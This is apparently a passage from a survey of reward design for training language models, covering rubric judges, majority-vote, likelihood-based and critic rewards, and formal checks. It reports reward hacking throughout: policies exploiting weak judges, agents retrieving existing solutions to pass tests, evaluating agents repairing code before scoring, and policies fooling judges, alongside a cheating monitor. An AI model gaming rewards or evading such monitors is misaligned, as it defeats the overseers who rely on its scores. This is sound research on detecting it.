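Instead of returning separate verdicts, the judge can read all the criteria at once and give one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall in Gunjal and colleagues' study. They tested it on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark:

| What the judge saw during training | Score |
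|---|---|
| Only the question and the policy's answer | 23.9% |
| Also a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and a rubric made from a reference answer helped most. However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the policies on HealthBench, so a policy that learned to exploit the judge's errors could have raised both its reward and its HealthBench score. A later study by some of the same researchers shows that policies do exploit this judge.

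### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

The false bridge summary could get full marks in two ways. The judge might overlook "unanimously" and wrongly mark the criterion on unsupported claims as met, an error that a better judge would avoid. Or the rubric might lack that criterion, in which case even a perfect judge would give the summary 7 out of 7.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined these faults separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three frontier models check the verdicts. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three models rejected:

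| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, most of the new credit the policy received came from judge errors. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

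The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer did not state. In the rest, it accepted a related topic or concept in place of the exact claim.

Checking every verdict with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a cheaper warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and a script compares how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the point where the frontier models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept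 rising.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the problems with the rubrics. When comparing medical answers, the frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

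The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to getting facts right or leaving things out. Listing useful facts is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. As training progressed, answers got longer and contained more false claims.

This evidence is correlational, and each setup had one training run. The three checking models may also share mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which errors overlapped so much that nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

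### Trading one criterion for another

A weighted sum can itself do harm, because it lets a policy make up for missing an essential criterion by earning easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria that training had not used. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

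The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the two criteria about results in the median rubric form one group and the two about side effects form another, the score for the comment-only patch drops from 0.67 to 0.33, and the score for the fix with the unrelated edit from 0.89 to 0.67. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

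Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none, so long answers were not the main cause. The full method reached 36.8, far below the untrained model's 54.1. Missing criteria may account for some of the remaining loss. Having the judge give a single verdict on each group may also contribute, because Mahmoud and colleagues found many cases where judges wrongly gave credit for compound requirements. Judging each criterion separately and combining the verdicts with a script might work better.

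When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the rubric-trained policy to the untrained model for writing tasks. For science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so a study with only one judge could have reached either conclusion, depending on which judge it used.

The paper also describes a useful check that needs no training. The researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the ordinary rubric reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A developer could run a similar check by deleting a key fact from a summary, or the fix from a patch, and recording how the score changes.

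*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of criteria at each training step so that the policy cannot adapt to a fixed list. Every 20 steps, it measures exploitation by scoring the same answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see when policies began to exploit them. According to Gupta and Joshi, exploitation began after 68 to 478 steps, and policies never exploited two of the eight biases. An auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six runs in which exploitation occurred.

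### Rubrics for patches and sourced reports

A rubric can replace tests that are difficult to set up. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored a project and wrote criteria about how much code a patch should change, whether it cheats, what the issue requires, and how the program should behave. A judge then scored patches against these criteria without running them.

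The researchers used these scores to choose one of 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's tests:

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By a judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By a judge with a rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
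| By the benchmark's own tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

These results concern selection, and a policy trained on the same rubrics might learn to exploit them. The benchmark's tests are also an imperfect standard. For patches that passed the tests but got a low rubric score, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful objections, such as a missed cause or an untested case. The other 46% included criteria that demanded one particular fix, as an overly strict test does.

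For each task, an agent must explore the project once, for up to 30 turns, and a judge must then evaluate each patch. Judging can be cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps on instruction-following tasks. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 and then declined. Answers became a third shorter, so rubric rewards don't always encourage longer answers.

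The training work closest to summarisation is on long factual answers and reports. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) builds rubrics from key points, marks some as required, and attaches supporting evidence when a reference text is available. The required points discourage a policy from staying accurate by saying very little. For biographies, the method uses the full Wikipedia text, because shortening reference texts to save computation often removed important facts about the person's life.

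*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that search for sources and write reports. Half of the reward comes from the rubric, a fifth each from citation quality and format, and a tenth from searching enough. A report could score zero on citation quality and still get up to 0.8 out of 1. For summaries, a separate faithfulness check would need more than a fifth of the weight, or the ability to cancel the rest of the score.

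### What the Qwen Team asks of a verifier

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team applied several kinds of verifier to coding agents. The team says a verifier should be scalable (practical to run on the number of outputs in training), faithful to what the user wants, and robust (reliable on unusual outputs and while a policy optimises against its verdicts).

According to the paper, most approaches meet only two of these criteria. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover little of what the user wants. Language-model judges can assess more of what the user wants at scale, but policies learn to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but too slow. Rajan's results suggest that many test suites are less robust than the paper claims.

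The team studied four kinds of verifier: tests for repairing existing code, rubrics and interactive judges for web pages, user feedback for everyday work, and evaluating agents for whole projects. Most of the experiments use internal versions of Qwen models, and all the evidence comes from the company that develops them.

### Screening tasks and monitoring behaviour

An agent screened the tasks before training on tests began. It explored each project and judged whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. On tasks that people had labelled, the version most accurate at judging the match between tests and instructions reached 76% precision and 87% recall. It judged the clarity of instructions with 100% precision and 83% recall, and averaged 27 turns per task. Training on the screened tasks improved results on two SWE-bench variants and left those on SWE-bench Verified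 about the same.

Tests check only the final code, so they can't distinguish a fix that an agent worked out from one it found elsewhere. In one set of training attempts, the 4.3% that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. The team therefore added a monitor that lowers the reward when an agent's actions match a known pattern of cheating. A reviewing agent regularly inspects new attempts and adds recurring patterns to the monitor.

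The table shows averages over three SWE-bench variants. The totals are the sums of the two rows above them:

| Attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no cheating detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, cheating detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell, so an evaluation that used only tests would have favoured the policy that cheated more.

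However, the same monitor both shaped the training and counted the cheating, so if the policy learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise, they would count as honest passes. Having people review a sample of the passes counted as honest would show how much of the gain is real. Monitoring also requires another check of every attempt. It is less useful for a summariser that works only from a given text, which has few hidden ways to get a high score.

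### Evaluators that run the program

For web pages, the team first tried a judge that read the code and looked at screenshots, using rubrics with an average of 26 items. The judge ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Ties may explain some of the disagreement, but as with scores for summaries, a good ranking of models is not enough for GRPO.

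Policies also learned to write longer code to get higher scores from judges that only inspected code and screenshots. The team's interactive judge instead plans actions such as clicks and form entries, carries them out in a browser, and scores the recorded behaviour. With this judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. Training on the best of four attempts, as chosen by this judge, raised a model's score in human evaluation from 78 to 84.

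For whole projects, an evaluating agent turns the written specification into a checklist, tests the program and gives an overall score. Early versions often read the code without running it, and some repaired faults before scoring or gave reasons to discount failed tests. With better instructions, the agent chose the best of up to four projects on 67% of tasks, up from 58%, but more detailed instructions lowered this to 60%.

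The team then used the agent to choose training examples:

| Training examples | Number | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 11.41 |
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Selected by the evaluating agent | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All examples | 19,050 | 24.75 |

Selecting examples improved the score when the number of examples was equal, but training on all of them gave the highest score. The main benefit of selection was therefore less training, which has to be weighed against the work of having an agent inspect every project. The agent used the same model that had written the projects, so it may have overlooked its own mistakes. A similar agent could search a long source for evidence for each claim in a summary, but these experiments covered only code.

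### Users as verifiers

Users know what they wanted better than any judge does, but they rarely give scores. They usually move on when something works and comment when it doesn't. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 records of its company's senior software engineers working with a coding assistant. A language model labelled each of the engineers' replies by what it implied about the assistant's previous work. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

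The most successful training method made approved stretches of work more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the starting model. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 54.2% and 14.8% for ordinary training that ignored the labels. These scores come from each method's best checkpoint, which can exaggerate differences if scores fluctuate. In another test, ignoring the rejected stretches lowered the average score from 41.8% to 37.2%, so work that users criticised still contained much that was useful.

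Such feedback needs no paid raters, but it requires many users, permission to train on their conversations, and a model to interpret their replies. It also suits code better than summaries, because an engineer can run a program and see it fail, while someone who asks for a summary often hasn't read the source. That reader could call the bridge summary useful without learning that "unanimously" was false.

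### Does every fixed reward stop working?

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so the verifier must improve with it. The weak medical judge and the web-page judges that policies exploited by writing longer code both fit this view. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study in which policies trained with stronger, reasoning judges learned to fool the separate judge that evaluated them. Those policies won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

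Other results are less discouraging. Wrong credits did not rise with the stronger judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, and Zhang found no growth in false positives from weak tests over 800 steps. Those runs were too short to show what a much more capable policy would do. Still, the claim is too broad, because a stronger policy cannot produce false positives if a sound proof checker enforces a correct specification that covers the whole task.

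The monitoring experiment doesn't settle the matter either. It compared a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, so it can't show whether a monitor that was never updated would have failed.

Changing the reward during training can make the policy drift too far. *AMARIS* (2026) creates, revises and reweights criteria as training proceeds, but keeps a core set unchanged to prevent this. Rewards from different versions of a rubric are also hard to compare, so developers still need a separate, fixed evaluation to tell whether the policy is improving.

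### Critiques that help people judge

A model can also help people judge outputs by pointing out possible faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and people found about 50% more flaws when they had these critiques. For the false bridge summary, a useful critique would point to the 7–4 vote in the source, which a hurried reader might miss.

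McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained a critic partly on programs into which people had inserted bugs. For naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported such bugs less often than the critic did alone.

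A person still makes each decision, so this method is too slow to score every sample in GRPO. It is better suited to labelling data for a reward model or spot-checking a judge's verdicts. Critiques can also influence reviewers too much, as the models' explanations may have done in Atasoy and colleagues' review of labels. Having some reviewers decide before they see the critique would help measure that influence.

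## Rewards from agreement, likelihood and partial checks

Several methods are meant to avoid most of the work of writing a test suite or rubric. They base the reward on agreement among the policy's own answers, the probability of a known good answer, or a check of only part of the task.

### Rewarding the most common answer

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths questions without the answer key. For each question, the model writes 64 responses and a script extracts their final answers. The most common answer becomes the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trains the model on 32 of the responses.

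Most of these rewards can be right even when most labels are wrong. Suppose the right answer is 42, and ten responses give 17 twice, 42 once, and seven other wrong numbers once each. The label is then 17, but the seven other wrong responses correctly get a reward of 0, so seven of the ten rewards are right.

Zuo and colleagues measured this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards were correct, although only 37% of the labels were correct. A correct label makes every reward correct, so about 87% of the rewards on questions with a wrong label must have been correct too. The policy's wrong answers varied widely, and its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses.

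The 92% makes the reward look better than it is. In the example, both positive rewards go to wrong responses and the one correct response gets none, so the false-negative rate is 100%, the false-positive rate is 22%, and J is −0.22. Whenever the vote picks a wrong answer, no correct response is rewarded and some wrong ones are. A policy that gave 64 different wrong answers to each question would have 98% of its rewards right but would learn nothing useful from them. The useful signal comes from questions where the vote is right.

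Still, the short-run gains were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 26.8% to 35.0%. In one experiment, the trained policy's average score was more than 20 points above the untrained model's majority-vote score, so training did more than teach the policy to reproduce the original vote. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45.4 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 16.8 on the hardest.

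However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have memorised some of these benchmarks, as described earlier. Llama's smaller gains are less likely to come from memorisation.

### Why the gains don't last

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on TTRL, trained for longer and on more data. They used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as the true answers. Later the reward kept rising while its accuracy and the held-out scores fell. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In one run, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps.

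The explanation starts from the KL-penalised objective used for summarisers. Let p be the share of responses that give the majority answer. If training fully optimised the reward from one vote, the new share would be

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the majority answer's share would grow from 30% to 54%, then 76%, then 90%. Real training moves only part of the way in each step, but in the same direction. As long as the majority answer doesn't change, its share approaches 100%, whether it is right or wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains votes in each round.

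The size of the training set strongly affects whether training collapses. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. This probably helps explain TTRL's results, since TTRL trained on small benchmarks. With few problems, the policy seems to become more certain about them without changing much in general.

He, Zuo and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong, and training on them still raised scores on two other benchmarks. They suggest that making the policy more certain helps wherever it already tends towards the right answer. Whatever the cause, higher held-out scores are not evidence that the labels were right.

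Averages can also hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that policies lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

### Agreement between programs

Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a vote on programs has to compare what they do. Methods described earlier use such votes to choose among samples. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a vote as a reward. The model writes inputs for each task, without expected outputs. A script runs a group of programs on these inputs, and each program's score is the share of inputs on which it gives the most common output.

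Suppose four programs for the median task run on [5], [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3, 4], and three of them wrongly return the upper middle element when a list has even length. All four agree on the first two lists. On the last, the faulty programs return 3 and the correct one returns 2.5. The faulty programs match the majority on every list and score 1, while the correct one matches it on two of the three and scores 0.67. GRPO therefore gives each faulty program an advantage of +0.58 and the correct one −1.73.

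On the LiveCodeBench benchmark, programs that agreed with the majority on every input still failed the hidden tests 44.2% of the time for a 4-billion-parameter model and 51.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Programs with agreement scores of 0.5 or less failed over 91% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that low agreement is a more reliable signal than full agreement. Part of the difference arises because about three-quarters of all the untrained models' programs were wrong. The conclusion still holds for training, because penalties for low agreement would nearly always fall on wrong programs, while about half of the programs rewarded for full agreement would be wrong.

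Their method therefore uses only the lower-scoring half of each group, mostly to make those programs less likely, and adds a penalty if the policy's output becomes too random. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench:

| Training signal | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| Agreement, with ordinary GRPO | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| Agreement, using only the lower half | 36.7% | 46.3% |
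| Public tests with known outputs | 33.8% | 35.4% |

Ordinary GRPO on the agreement score barely raised pass@1 and lowered pass@16, while the cautious version improved both. The cautious version gained more on CodeContests, raising pass@1 from 25.1% to 42.1%, although it had not trained on that dataset. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a general change in how the policy writes programs.

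*Majority Voting for Code Generation* reports smaller gains from rewarding agreement directly. On held-out tasks, the average success rate rose from 31.6% to 34.5%. When the researchers trained on the whole benchmark, the share of tasks solved by at least one of 64 samples fell from 48.9% to between 44.2% and 46.6%. The falls are within the margins of error but occurred in all four training runs. The paper's explanation is that wrong programs often agree with each other, which makes agreement a less reliable reward for code than for maths, where wrong answers vary more.

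This method verifies that a program behaves like the policy's other programs on some inputs. It assumes that the most common behaviour is correct, which is least likely on the tasks where the policy most needs to improve.

### Why a vote doesn't suit summaries

Summaries have no final answer to extract and no code to run. Two faithful summaries of the bridge item can differ in nearly every word, so exact matching would produce no majority.

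A vote can compare meanings instead. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* describes a method by Jiang and colleagues that represents each response's meaning as a vector and scores the response by its average similarity to the others. But the false bridge summary differs from the faithful one only by the word "unanimously", so their vectors would probably be very close. If most of the policy's summaries contained the error, the faithful one would score slightly lower for leaving it out. The method would also favour the most typical summary, even if a less typical one served the reader better.

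A reward for the policy's confidence in its own output needs no comparison, so it could be used directly on summaries. He, Zuo and colleagues tested several such rewards on maths. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra word lowers the product of the word probabilities. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Both faults would harm a summary just as much.

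Rewards based on agreement also don't use the source, which is the most useful evidence available. A claim-support check compares the summary directly with the source.

### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

If someone has already written a good reference answer, a script can compute the probability that the policy assigns to it. Gupta and Joshi describe two methods of this kind, VeriFree and RLPR. In VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning, the script then inserts the reference answer after it, and the reward is the probability that the policy assigns to that answer. For example, if the reference answer is 42 and the policy assigns it a probability of 0.8 after one line of reasoning and 0.1 after another, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.1.

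When only one answer is correct, VeriFree's reward has the same average as an exact-match check. If the correct answer is 42 and the policy would write it with probability 0.8, a check on sampled answers would return 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.8. VeriFree computes this average without sampling the answer.

The probability of a long answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.12. RLPR averages the token probabilities instead, which gives 0.9. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, this reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, with correctness determined by human labels, compared with 69% for a verifier model and 61% for a rule-based checker.

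JEPO, from Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, aims at long answers such as mathematical proofs. It treats the reasoning z as a hidden step between the question x and the reference answer y*, and uses the inequality

log P(y*|x) ≥ average over z of log P(y*|x, z)

Raising the right-hand side raises a lower bound on the probability of the reference answer. The logarithm heavily penalises reasoning that gives the answer a probability near zero. If two equally likely lines of reasoning give it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005, the left-hand side is −1.4 and the right-hand side is −3.0.

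Tang and colleagues report that JEPO matched ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems with checkable answers. On data that included proofs, JEPO did better at approximately matching the reference answers and assigned higher probability to held-out reference answers. Neither measure establishes that the policy's own proofs are valid.

These methods measure how well the policy's reasoning predicts a reference text, and they never check the answer that the policy would write. They assume that the reference is good and that any reasoning that predicts it is also good. They work on code or summaries only where a reference exists, so for summaries they lack the main advantage of reference-free scoring.

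Likelihood rewards also penalise paraphrase. If the reasoning leads to "the council approved the repair", a reference beginning "Councillors voted 7 to 4 to fix" becomes less probable, although both are faithful. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers to VeriFree helped only slightly. In code, a plan for a different but correct fix would lower the probability of the reference fix, much as an overly strict test rejects an unexpected function name. If a reference summary contains a name that the source never mentions, reasoning that leads the policy to invent that name earns a higher reward.

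### Testing one suspected fault

An output that fails even one requirement is not fully correct. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to avoid checking every requirement. A generator writes an output, and a second model, the critic, names one requirement that the output probably fails, such as stating a date correctly or handling an untested input. An external validator then checks only that requirement. If the output fails the check, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed.

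If the validator is always right, this reward has no false negatives, because a correct output has no faults to find. It has a false positive whenever the critic overlooks the faults in a wrong output. The critic trains alongside the generator so that it keeps finding new kinds of mistake.

For biographies, the validator was FActScore, which checks facts against Wikipedia. These are the results for Qwen3-8B writing eight sentences about each of 50 people not used in training:

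| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC did about as well as checking every fact, with less than a fifth of the checks. However, FActScore was both the validator and the final measure, so the results would not show whether the policy had learned to exploit FActScore's errors.

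Two further experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model tested how much the method depends on the validator and the critic. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell slightly below the original model's. When they froze the critic, the share was 0.825, a little above the full method's 0.817, but the generator achieved this by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6.

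The gains on code were smaller. Averaged over several benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct scored 55.1% before training, 55.9% after training on ordinary tests and 56.6% after RLAC. RLAC used 2,000 problems and ran 192,000 tests, compared with about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million tests for training on ordinary tests. The share of a frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error again fell, from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

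The validator is the weak point for code. Testing the median function on [1, 2, 3, 4] requires knowing that the answer is 2.5, and the critic could get that wrong. Wu and colleagues used a simulated validator, which they acknowledge was noisy.

The method should also suit faithfulness in summaries. A critic could flag "unanimously", and a claim-support checker could compare that word with the source. For coverage, a validator could confirm that a fact is missing, but it would also have to assess whether the reader needs that fact. Without a coverage check, a summariser could avoid criticism by saying less, as the biography writer did.

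### Comparing solutions when nobody knows the best one

In some programming tasks, a script can score a solution exactly even though nobody knows the best possible score. If the task is to plan a delivery route, for example, the script can confirm that the route visits every address and then add up its length. A 90 km route is better than a 100 km one even if the shortest route is unknown.

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) introduces RiVER, a method that checks whether each solution is feasible and compares the feasible ones by their objective value. This suits GRPO, which compares solutions within a group. The training tasks came from AtCoder's heuristic programming contests. The paper reports gains on similar scored tasks and on pass/fail programming benchmarks.

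The script verifies feasibility and score on the instances it runs, and the method relies on the score measuring what the user wants. That is reasonable for a route or a schedule. A bug fix usually has no such score, although speed could serve as one once other checks have shown the program is correct. A summary's length is easy to measure, but a feasible summary would have to be faithful and cover what the reader needs, so the hardest judgements would still have to be made.

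### Anchoring a vote with a few exact checks

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some errors in majority labels cannot in general be found or corrected without outside supervision. But a small amount may be enough. Gupta and Joshi describe three versions of this approach, all tested on reasoning problems.

The strictest version translates the majority answer into a formal statement and requires a proof of it in Lean, a proof-checking language. Policies trained this way scored about the same as policies trained on true answers when averaged over nine benchmarks (for example, 35.40 against 35.56). A second version uses correct labels for 20% of the problems. These labels prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

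The third version, from *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, gives more weight to votes that a tool has confirmed. Suppose the answer 17 has five votes and 42 has four, and the tool confirms one vote for 17 and two for 42. If a confirmed vote counts three times, 42 wins by 8 to 7. Only 25% to 39% of the tool's confirmations were right, yet the weighted vote beat the ordinary one for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every unconfirmed vote made results worse. An unreliable check can therefore still be useful if it influences the vote without deciding it alone.

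In each case, the outside check covers only some answers, and the rest of the reward still assumes that agreement indicates correctness. For code, trusted tests on a few tasks could serve as the outside check. For summaries, people could label some of the claims, but there is no reliable vote to check against those labels, so they would probably be more useful for correcting a faithfulness checker.

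He, Zuo and colleagues argue that outside checks scale better than agreement because a compiler or proof checker doesn't become less reliable as the policy improves. This holds for the properties that the tool checks. They also count running a test suite as such a check, but a stronger policy may find more faulty programs that pass the suite.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A formal specification is the strictest of these partial checks, because a proof covers every valid input. But the specification may not match the intended problem, and evidence suggests that such mismatches are common.

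Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman of five benchmarks for proving theorems in Lean. It reports 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were vacuous, meaning true for trivial reasons. For instance, any claim about all lists that are both empty and two elements long is true, because no such list exists. Faults like this inflate scores, while unprovable statements lower them. The number of findings doesn't show what share of the statements were faulty.

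In the system that required a Lean proof of the majority answer, 84.5% of accepted answers were correct, so about one in six was wrong despite the proof. The system's training results suggest that some such errors are tolerable, at least while the policy hasn't learned to exploit them. As described earlier, the specifications that language models write for programming tasks are often unfaithful too, and a policy trained on those could earn full reward for proving the wrong thing.

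For code, a proof means people check the specification instead of each program, which is worthwhile if one specification serves many attempts. For summaries, a formal rule can cover only surface features. For example, a script could require every number in a summary to appear in the source. It would catch "11 votes to 4" in a summary of the bridge item but would pass "unanimously", which contains no number.
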